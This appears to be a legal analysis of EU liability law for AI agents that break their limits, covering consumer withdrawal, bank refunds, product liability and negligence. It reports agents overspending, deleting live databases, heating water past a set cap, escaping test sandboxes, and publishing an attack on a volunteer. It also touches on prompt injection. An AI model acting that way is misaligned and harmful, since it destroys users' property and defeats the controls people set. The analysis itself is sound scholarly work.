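This consumer, however, can avoid most of the dispute by using her right of withdrawal. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives her 14 days after receiving the phone to withdraw from the online purchase without giving a reason. Since June 2026, online shops have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. The shop must refund the €780 and the standard delivery charge. She may have to pay the return postage, and she owes compensation if she uses the phone more than she needs to test it. She does not have to decide first whether the contract is valid, because the Federal Court of Justice held in 2009 that a consumer can withdraw even from a void contract.

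Withdrawal is therefore better for her than avoiding the contract for mistake, because she does not owe the shop its reliance loss. But the right to withdraw does not cover plane tickets, hotel rooms for fixed dates, made-to-order goods or purchases from private sellers. A consumer whose agent books a €780 hotel room for next weekend, with no free cancellation, must rely on the rules on mistake or authority instead. So must any company, because only consumers have the right to withdraw.

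A consumer may also have a defence under the same directive, which requires a shop to make sure that she explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the shop fails to do this, she is not bound. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, considers it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for her. If it cannot, no purchase that an agent completes by itself binds a consumer, even if it is within her spending limit. That would protect her from overspending but also make shops reluctant to sell to agents. The problem is greatest when an agent orders through a direct software connection, where there may be no button to click.

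### Whether the bank must refund the payment

If the agent has already paid, the consumer can also ask her bank for a refund. The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reason to suspect her of fraud. She must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest. The bank does not generally have to refund a payment she authorised.

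Under Article 64, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form she and her bank agreed on. The directive does not specify whether an AI agent can give that consent, or what happens if the agent exceeds its authority in giving it. Busch observes that existing rules give little guidance on who bears the risk when an agent authorises a payment it should not have.

The case is simplest if she approved the payment herself. Banks must normally require "strong customer authentication", which combines two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and ties an online payment to a specific amount and payee. If her banking app showed €780 and the shop's name and she pressed "approve", she authorised the payment, even if she barely looked at the screen. Her approval might also ratify the purchase. A payment of this size usually needs this step, because the exemption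 for low-risk online payments stops at €500. Other exemptions exist, such as the one for shops the customer has put on a list of trusted payees.

The question is harder if the agent completed the payment without her. The bank will say that she consented because the agent used valid credentials in the agreed form, and she will say that her consent ended at €500. The wording of Article 64 favours the bank if she stated the limit only in her instructions to the agent, because the form of consent is agreed between her and the bank, but it favours her if the limit was part of the payment method. Gilbert + Tobin reports that Mastercard and Visa have released systems that let agents pay with tokens, which stand in for the card. If the bank had issued a token with a €500 cap, a €780 payment would fall outside what she and the bank had agreed. The bank also has the burden of proof, and under Article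 72 a record that somebody used her card is not necessarily enough to show that she authorised the payment.

Under Article 74, a customer may have to bear the first €50 of an unauthorised payment only if the loss came from a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, such as a card. An agent that overspends with a card its user gave it has not stolen anything, and "misappropriated" is a poor description of what it did. The bank would then owe her the full €780. She also bears no loss if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, unless she acted fraudulently.

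The larger risk for the customer is that she can lose the whole refund if she intentionally or through gross negligence breaks her duty to keep her credentials safe or to follow the terms for using the card. A bank might forbid customers to share passwords with any third party, including software, and then refuse a refund to someone who typed her password into an agent. Or its terms might state that every payment made with her credentials counts as hers.

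The directive limits what such terms can do. The conditions for using a card must be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and a bank cannot contract out of the refund rules to a consumer's disadvantage. Breaching the terms is not automatically gross negligence, and a bank that offers a way for agents to pay can hardly call a customer grossly negligent for using it. Companies have less protection, because a bank and a business customer may agree to exclude some of these rules, including those on proof and on the customer's share of the loss.

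Even an authorised card payment is sometimes refundable. Article 76 covers payments made through the payee if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The typical example is a car rental company that later charges a large sum. If the consumer's authorisation was her general permission to the agent, it did not state an exact amount, and she could ask for a refund within eight weeks. But if she authorised the payment through the agent's click at the checkout, the amount was stated as €780 and she has no right to a refund under Article 76.

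The EU is replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, on which the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in November 2025. The agreement includes a transition period of more than a year, so the 2015 directive still governs payments that agents make today. The regulation's best-known new protection is a refund for customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. It would not cover the phone, because an agent that ignores a budget is not a fraudster posing as a bank.

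A refund from the bank does not cancel the purchase. If the contract is valid and the consumer keeps the phone, she still owes the shop €780, and the shop can sue her for it. She therefore also needs to withdraw from the contract or contest it, and the 14 days for withdrawal may run out while she is disputing the payment with her bank.

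## Product liability for an agent that oversteps its limits

In the deletion case, a coding agent deleted a consumer's family photos, and she needs €3,000 to restore them. A right to withdraw from a purchase does not help her. Product liability lets her claim from the company that built the agent, even though she has no contract with it, only with the company that stored the photos.

Under product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. This is strict liability, but the victim must still establish that the product was defective. Whether an agent that ignores its instructions is legally defective depends on what it did and how its builder designed it.

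### The 1985 rules and the new directive

The EU has had common rules on product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces them for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software by itself was a product under the 1985 directive. The new EU directive includes software in its definition of a product. Under recital 13, this covers AI systems, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. According to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the new rules also cover lost data for the first time. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) adds that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

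The starting date is hard to apply to an agent. A product is "placed on the market" when somebody first supplies it in the EU. For physical goods, EU product law applies this test to each item, so a phone sold in 2027 comes under the new rules even if the model dates from 2025. An agent that runs on its builder's servers isn't supplied as separate items. If only its first release counts, today's coding agents could stay under the 1985 rules for years.

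The recitals may offer a way around this, because under them a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and a software update can be such a modification. Moving an agent to a much more capable model might qualify if this creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. But unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must also be one that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Builders replace their models every few months and can easily say that they foresaw the change. The consumer's claim may depend on whether the updated agent counts as a new product, since the old rules probably give her nothing for her photos.

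The directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and these are due by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the law applies from 9 December. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill in Austria's parliament.

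If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there cannot rely on the directive itself against a company, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Her national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that isn't enough, she may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

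A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. Recital 13 adds that providers of AI systems under the AI Act count as manufacturers, so the agent builder will usually be one. The French news site ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. The definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use, so a software company that builds a coding agent and uses it only internally can be liable as a manufacturer.

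The model is a component of the agent. If the agent calls the model over the internet, the model may instead be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The directive treats related services as components too. Under Article 8, the victim can claim from both the builder and the model provider if the model was defective, made the agent defective, and was included in the agent with the builder's consent. In a case like PocketOS, the builder would be Cursor and the model provider would be Anthropic. Each would owe the victim the full amount, however they divide it between themselves.

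The model provider can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in the design of the agent as a whole or in the builder's instructions to the provider. Suppose a model very occasionally produces a command to delete a database, and the builder's harness carries out every command without checking it. The provider would argue that the defect is in the harness. This defence is weaker if the model produced the command despite a plain instruction not to touch the database, because the victim can then point to a fault in the model itself.

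The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a builder puts a volunteer's defective open-source tool into a commercial agent, the builder is liable, not the volunteer. A company that offers a free agent in exchange for personal data is still acting commercially if it uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

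Many agents come from American companies, which a European consumer may find hard to sue. The directive therefore also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. These rules were written with physical goods in mind, and an agent that a customer downloads directly from California may have no importer. An authorised representative is more likely to exist, because the AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one. The directive's definition of a representative refers to a written mandate for specified tasks and seems wide enough to include one appointed under the AI Act. If so, a victim could sue the representative in the EU over a defective model.

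A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Denmark wants to keep an additional rule. Reed Smith reports that once the victim had proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, a Danish distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

### What people may expect of an agent

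Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". The expectation is that of the public at large, not of a particular consumer or the builder's engineers. The test concerns safety rather than quality, so an agent isn't defective under the directive merely because it writes slow code or books a dull hotel.

A court has to consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 are important for agents.

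The first factor is how the manufacturer presents the product. A manufacturer that advertises an agent as safe to leave running overnight raises the level of safety people may expect. It cannot lower that level just by adding a notice that the agent makes mistakes, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Instructions still count, and the product is safer if the manufacturer explains how to give the agent read-only access and makes this the default. A warning that is hard to find in the documentation does little.

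Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. Similarly, someone supervising an agent may approve forty harmless commands and then approve the next one without reading it. Companies also often give agents more access than the task needs. Builders should account for both when designing an agent.

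Whether a product is defective also depends on its ability to keep learning and on the effect of other products that people will connect to it. A coding agent that remembers earlier sessions might learn to treat a database as disposable because engineers once let it delete a copy. The agent's maker has to consider how such learning could affect the agent's safety.

Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" when that behaviour causes harm. Read literally, this could make the manufacturer of any agent based on a language model liable for any covered harm, whether or not the agent was defective.

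That reading goes too far, because recitals are not binding and Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. The sentence also follows a passage about products that learn after sale, which may explain why it refers to behaviour that a product "develops". Its most natural effect is to stop a builder from defending itself by saying that nobody programmed the agent to delete the database and nobody could have predicted that it would. This should also apply to an agent that has learned nothing since its release, because the builder chose a technology whose behaviour it could not fully specify.

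### Whether breaking a limit is a defect

An agent can break a limit without being unsafe. The shopping agent that spent €780 instead of €500 disobeyed a clear instruction but did not endanger anyone's health, property or data. A court would probably see this as a failure to do the job properly. An agent that deletes a database it should have left alone, by contrast, destroys something the directive protects.

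In the deletion case, the company had clearly told the agent to leave live systems alone. People may reasonably expect an agent that accepts written limits to keep to them, at least when breaking them would destroy data. The builder will argue that no language model follows every instruction and that users know this. But Claude Code kept to every stated limit in the harmless tasks set by Qu and colleagues, so the expectation is probably achievable.

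The builder's better argument is about rates. Suppose its agent breaks a clear limit once in 100,000 tasks. Is it defective?

In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack and injured a child. It held the manufacturer strictly liable for such an isolated defect, even if no inspection could have caught it. If an agent's single breach of its limits is like the cracked bottle, this precedent makes the builder liable however rarely such breaches happen.

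But the cracked bottle differed from the other bottles, whereas every user of an agent gets the same software. The one failure in 100,000 is a property of the design, so it seems more accurate to judge the design as a whole, including the harness. The failure rate then matters, as does what the builder did to limit the damage when the model fails. The victim would often win under this approach too. A design that lets one bad output erase a live database, with no confirmation step and no way to restore the data, offers little safety even if bad outputs are rare.

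One successful claim could also help other victims. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same version of an agent arguably belong to the same series.

Now suppose the engineer had given a vague instruction, "clean up the old test data", and the agent deleted the live database because some of its tables had "test" in their names. The engineer set no express limit, but the deletion was obviously outside the purpose of the request. Whether the agent is defective depends on how a safe agent would handle an ambiguous instruction when one interpretation leads to an irreversible act. It could ask or make a copy first, and an agent that does neither is probably defective.

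The builder's defence gets stronger as the instruction gets more specific. If the engineer had named the live database and told the agent to delete it, the agent would have done what it was asked, and the mistake would be the company's. In a less clear-cut case, an agent that moves files to an archive, where they can be recovered for thirty days, might misread many requests without being defective, because nobody loses anything for good.

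An attacker might manipulate the agent by uploading a file with hidden instructions to erase the database. Article 7 requires courts to consider cybersecurity, and under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the harm. A manufacturer whose agent has a serious vulnerability therefore cannot avoid liability by referring the victim to the attacker.

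A vulnerability to prompt injection makes an agent defective only if it leaves the agent less safe than the public may expect. People can expect that a sentence in a customer's file will not be enough to wipe a company's data, even if they cannot expect the model to recognise every trick. Builders will argue that they cannot stop every prompt injection, but they can meet that expectation with limits outside the model. If an attacker instead stole an administrator's password and gave the agent an ordinary order, the agent might not be defective.

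Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find an agent defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. A claimant can use the better agent's safeguards as evidence of what was feasible, but also needs other evidence.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons, not companies, can be victims under the directive. Article 6 limits the kinds of damage they can claim for.

| Loss | Covered? | Example |
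|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | An agent overheats the water and somebody is scalded |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | An agent ruins a private laptop |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Only if not used for professional purposes | The family photos |
| Pure economic loss | No | The phone that cost €280 too much |
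| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself | The rejected job applicants |

The directive covers damage to property used for both work and private life, but not the loss of data used for both. For example, it covers damage to a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for work and family life, but not the loss of portraits of her children that she also uses in her portfolio. According to Recital 22, the exclusion for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

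Leaking data does not count as destroying it under product liability law. If an agent emails someone's private photos to a stranger, the owner still has them, so she must rely on data protection law instead.

The directive excludes pure economic loss, which rules out many of the most likely claims over agents, because agents often spend, transfer or lose money without damaging anything. ActuIA cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their credentials would have to bear the resulting losses. Those customers could not recover such losses from the agent's builder under the directive, although banks in the EU must still follow the refund rules for unauthorised payments.

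Once the directive covers the damage, the victim can recover all the material losses that follow from it. If an agent injures someone, she can claim lost wages, even though lost wages alone would be pure economic loss. She can also claim compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Member states may not cap the amount of her claim under the directive, and no contract term can limit it, so a clause in the agent's terms of service capping damages at one month's subscription has no effect on that claim.

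### How a victim can prove her case

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult if she had to explain why a language model produced a certain command, so the directive helps her in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to create a new document, such as a readable timeline of what the agent did. The German government estimates in its bill that claimants will ask for disclosure in about 1,000 of some 10,000 product liability cases a year.

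The consumer in the deletion case needs to know what the company told the agent and which commands the agent then ran. If she sues the builder, Article 9 covers only the evidence that the builder has. The builder may have all of it if the agent ran on its servers. But if the company that used the agent has the instructions and logs, she depends on national rules for obtaining evidence from third parties, which the directive does not harmonise.

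Article 10 also tells courts to presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The second presumption means the AI Act can affect compensation. Recital 46 applies it to a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires, so a high-risk agent without them could be presumed defective. The presumption won't help claimants much against ordinary coding agents, because the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them.

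An obvious malfunction is easier to argue. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that erases a live database after its user told it to leave live systems alone comes close to that, if the claimant can prove the instruction. The builder would argue that the software worked as designed and only the model's judgement was poor, but this is a weak defence for a product whose main function is to turn instructions into actions. If the instruction was vague, the malfunction is far from obvious.

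If none of these presumptions applies, the claimant can rely on a more general one. She must show that she faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, in particular because of technical complexity. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that the difficulties are excessive. She must also show that a defect is likely, which is easier than meeting the high standard of proof that many national courts usually require. The same rule can help her prove the causal link.

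The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but businesses still worry about them. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". That would help claimants, but it may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. The help with evidence applies only to product liability. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have offered similar help in negligence cases.

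### Defences, updates and modifications

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could help the developer in the break-in case, whose agent escaped during a test. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this will seldom be true of an agent that broke its limits.

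Builders are more likely to rely on the defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a small builder cannot say that it hadn't read the research. It is well known that agents sometimes ignore instructions, misread vague requests and act on hidden text, and failure rates have been published. The mineral water case suggests that a builder could not use the defence by arguing that nobody could have discovered the particular sequence of steps that led to this deletion. The court refused the defence in that case because the danger of cracked bottles was known, even though no technique could reliably identify each cracked bottle.

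States may exclude the defence that a defect was impossible to discover. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The builder of an agent with such a defect could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

Traditionally, a manufacturer could also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence is largely unavailable for software that remains within the manufacturer's control. A builder has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else, so the builder of a cloud agent nearly always has it. If an update makes a safe agent unsafe, the builder is liable for the resulting harm. A builder can also be liable if it learns of a dangerous flaw and fails to supply the update needed to keep the agent safe. A provider that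 publishes a model's weights for others to download may lack this control because it cannot update the copies.

Anyone else who substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified agent. Suppose the original manufacturer requires human approval for every deletion, and the company deploying the agent rewrites the harness to remove that check. The company has probably created a new hazard and become the manufacturer. The original manufacturer can then argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the agent.

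The result changes if the builder offers a setting that skips all approvals. A company that turns it on is using the product as the builder made it, and the builder has to expect that people will do so. Similarly, a builder that presents a database connector as part of its agent is responsible for that connector even if another company supplies it. But under recital 18, a builder does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

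Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their rights generally expire ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### The photos and the lost revenue

If the builder released the coding agent after 8 December 2026, in a country that has transposed the directive, the consumer should be able to recover the €3,000 from the builder. She can claim for the loss of the photos because she is a natural person and used them only privately. The agent broke a clear limit and destroyed data, which is good evidence of a defect and perhaps an obvious malfunction. The model provider should be liable too if the model was itself defective.

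Under the German government's bill, she can demand the cost of restoring the photos and does not have to let the manufacturer try to restore them. General German law lets a debtor refuse disproportionate restoration costs, so the manufacturer might object that family pictures have no market value. It would be strange if that defeated her claim, since private files rarely have a market value and the directive expressly covers the cost of restoring them. But if the photos can't be recovered, she may receive very little, because German law does not normally award money for the sentimental value of lost possessions.

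The builder might also argue that the company should have kept backups and restricted the agent's access. This does not reduce the consumer's compensation, because the company is a third party. The builder could also argue that the consumer should have kept her own copies, and the directive allows a reduction if her negligence contributed to the loss. It is unclear how much care a court would demand, but someone who uses an online service specifically to keep her photos safe has a good argument that she was not negligent. If the photos can be restored from a backup for free, she has no material loss to claim for.

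She may also be able to sue the storage company under the same directive. If its storage service is software, the company is the manufacturer of that software. A photo service that lets one faulty command erase everything, with no backup, arguably lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The company would reply that it sells storage, which is a service, and that the directive doesn't cover services as such. The line between software and services is unclear for cloud products, so she would do better to sue the agent's builder as well, or to rely on her contract with the company.

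The business customer cannot recover its €200,000 under the directive. If the customer is incorporated, it has no claim, because only natural persons can claim. A sole trader's claim would also fail, because the directive excludes data used for work. If the database was unavailable for a day but no data was lost, the missing revenue would be pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover. The business customer therefore has to rely on its contract with the company or sue for negligence.

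### A heating agent that injures someone

A family lets an agent run its boiler and sets a maximum of 45°C for the tap water because small children use it. One night the agent heats the water to 65°C because electricity is cheap, and a visiting child scalds her hand the next morning.

This case also involves a breach of a clear limit, but the claim is much easier to make. The child was injured, and the directive protects anyone a defective product hurts, including a guest who never used the agent. Courts must consider the needs of the people a product is intended for, and a home heating system has to be safe around children. Water at 65°C from a tap limited to 45°C looks like an obvious malfunction. The child can claim the cost of her treatment and, as far as national law allows, compensation for pain.

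If the boiler's manufacturer built in the agent or approved it, the child can claim from the manufacturer too. If the family connected an agent of its own choice through an open interface, the manufacturer is not responsible for the agent, but it might still be liable for selling a boiler with no physical safeguard against scalding.

The starting date would matter less here than for the photos, because the 1985 directive already covers injuries. A boiler counts as a product under that directive even if the fault is in its software.

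If nobody had touched the hot water and the agent had only added €780 to the energy bill, the family would have no claim under either directive.

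## Negligence by the company that uses or builds the agent

The business customer that lost €200,000 in the deletion case cannot recover anything under product liability law, but it can still recover money if it shows that someone was careless. The possible defendants are the company that used the agent, with which the customer has a contract, and the company that built the agent, with which it has none.

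The EU has not harmonised the general law of negligence, so national rules apply. Courts have hardly begun to apply them to agents. Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, found no decided case that directly addressed the issue.

### What a claimant must prove

Under fault liability, a claimant generally has to prove that the law protects the interest the defendant harmed, that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and how much she lost. In common-law countries such as Ireland, the first of these requires her to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care.

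German and French courts judge negligence in much the same way. A German court compares the defendant with a prudent member of the same trade, and a French court compares it with a reasonable person in the same position. A company therefore cannot use its inexperience with AI agents as an excuse.

German and French law differ most on which interests they protect. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code lists life, body, health, freedom, property and "other rights". The list does not include money, so a claimant with a pure economic loss usually has no claim under this provision, however careless the defendant was. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, without listing protected interests, and article 1241 extends this to negligence.

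In 1958, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production it lost when a building firm cut the power cable supplying it, because the firm had not damaged the factory's own property. In 1970, France's Cour de cassation allowed a factory to recover compensation for lost production after a contractor's bulldozer broke a gas main. The German rule keeps a single mistake from making a small firm liable to every business in the district. French courts limit such claims by requiring that the loss be certain and a direct result of the fault, which gives judges more discretion.

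A German claimant can recover lost profit if it follows from damage to property. In 1964, the Federal Court of Justice compensated a farm for hatching eggs that spoiled in an incubator during a power cut, because the farm owned the eggs. A claim for profit lost through deleted data therefore depends largely on whether the deletion counts as property damage. The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that wiping data can damage the disk on which the disk's owner stored it, but a court in Konstanz disagreed a year later. The Karlsruhe view offers little help to customers whose data is stored on someone else's servers. Some scholars want courts to recognise a separate right to one's data, but the Federal Court of Justice has not done so.

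### Which acts could be careless

The claimant has to find a human decision, or a failure to make one, that a prudent company would have avoided.

The claimant's best argument for negligence is usually that the company gave the agent too much access. If a coding task needs only a test copy of a database, a company has little reason to give the agent an account that can delete the live one. The claimant can prove that the access was excessive without explaining why the model produced the command that deleted the database. Causation is also simple to prove, since an account without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

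A company may also be at fault for giving vague instructions, but in the deletion case the company clearly told the agent to leave live systems alone. The company would cite that instruction in its defence. The instruction is good evidence of what the company wanted but weaker evidence that it took care, because a written instruction does not stop a command from running.

A claimant can also argue that the company was negligent in letting the agent take an irreversible action without requiring anyone to approve it. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that some of an agent's actions leave no "safe state" to return to, so a prudent builder would require approval before the agent acts.

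Qu and colleagues provide evidence that it matters whether an agent is designed to ask before continuing. They ran four coding products through 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. The products differ in other ways, and the tests ran with separate permission checks switched off, so the figures don't isolate the effect of asking. But a builder whose product had one of the higher rates would find it hard to blame the model alone.

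It is harder to show that a missing approval step caused the harm than to show that excessive access did. The builder can argue that the engineer would have approved the deletion anyway. The claimant's response to that argument depends on what the approval request would have shown. An engineer might well approve "run this script?" without checking further, but probably not "permanently delete the live customer database?".

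Poor testing and ignored warnings can also count as carelessness. In one task set by Qu and colleagues, a user asked for a folder to be tidied. It held some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords. A builder that sells an agent to tidy files should test it on such a task before release. A company that saw its agent try to access live tables in March, but left its access unchanged until the deletion in April, is in a worse position than one that had no warning.

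### The argument that nobody could have foreseen the deletion

Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer "cannot really predict". A defendant could turn this into a defence:

1. A company is careless only if it could have foreseen the harm and avoided it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete this database, at this point in this task.
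3. Therefore, nobody was careless.

The second premise is often true. The engineers may have given the agent a hundred similar tasks without trouble, and the same instruction might not produce the deletion again.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises use "foresee" differently. German courts require only that the defendant could have foreseen this general kind of harm, not how it would come about. French law reaches a similar result, since a reasonable person guards against known dangers without knowing when they will cause harm. A restaurant can be negligent for leaving a wet floor unmarked even though it cannot predict which guest will slip. Likewise, a company that gives an agent power to delete live data needs to foresee only that the agent might misuse that power.

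Herbosch (2025) argues more broadly in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI should not be treated as an exception. Tort law, he writes, has dealt with similar uncertainty before, especially in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He thinks AI calls for targeted changes, mainly because it is complex and opaque. His article takes an economic approach and draws mostly on American law, but the medical comparison also works in Europe, since a patient can prove that a doctor ignored an obvious symptom without explaining every process in her body.

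The reply still needs evidence that this kind of harm was foreseeable when the defendant acted. A company that used an agent in early 2025 could say that it knew of no such deletions. By December 2026, a company can no longer credibly say so.

### What happened at Amazon and PocketOS

The 13-hour outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro happened in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder, citing a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

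Amazon disputes this interpretation and attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. If that account is right, Gardhouse and Oueslati's term "regional outage" is too strong.

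The Stack quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the Financial Times article, employees said Kiro inherited its access because the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

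Amazon's explanation that access was misconfigured would be a good defence for a company that only built the agent, but a poor one for a company that used it, because this is the kind of human mistake a claimant needs to prove negligence. Amazon was both builder and user. In the deletion case these are separate companies, so each would have a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This change shows that the precaution was practicable, but does not prove that Amazon was careless not to require it earlier. A court would also want to know whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for approval, which is unclear from Amazon's statement.

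The PocketOS deletion followed a similar pattern with worse results. Qu and colleagues note that the agent erased the live database together with a backup on the same storage volume. A prudent company could have prevented most of the harm without predicting anything about AI, since deleting a volume also deletes any backup on it. A customer could therefore base a claim solely on where the backup was stored, without arguing about the model.

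### How often models use access they were not given

Tests by developers provide more systematic evidence. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often three Anthropic models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

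The test appears to be Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts add urgency or tell the model to search, but none authorises it to leave the sandbox.

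Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, how often it uses what is there, and how often it does so without a reasonable basis for thinking this was allowed. The newer models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used something there without such a basis in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Pogorelec's figures seem to measure how often the models used what was outside the sandbox, whether or not they had a reasonable basis.

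Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models and switched off its products' safeguards for the tests, so these rates don't show how likely an agent is to misbehave in an ordinary office. The tests also measured use of outside resources, which is a different act from deleting a database. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

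The results are much better evidence that agents can foreseeably overstep than of how often they do. A developer that has measured and published this behaviour cannot call it unimaginable, and neither can a builder that read the results before choosing a model. A low rate can also help a defendant. Courts weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it, so it may be reasonable to trust a model that rarely oversteps with work that people can easily reverse. If the agent can change a live database, even a small risk justifies a cheap precaution.

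Siren also shows that one precaution takes little effort. According to 杨, telling the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on commands before they ran reduced unjustified use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. According to the same report, none of these measures replaces a properly configured sandbox.

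Some acts remain hard to foresee. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that, in February 2026, wrote and published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. Before that incident, few people who set an agent to write code would have considered the risk of defamation. The agent's owner would therefore have had a serious foreseeability defence, which will be weaker for later owners now that such an attack has happened.

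### How a breach of the AI Act could help

The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, but a German court could allow one under section 823(2) of the Civil Code for a breach of the Act. This provision makes a person liable for culpably breaking a "protective statute", meaning a rule that aims to protect individuals and not only the public. The claimant must belong to the group the rule protects and have suffered the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A claimant who meets both conditions can recover even pure economic loss.

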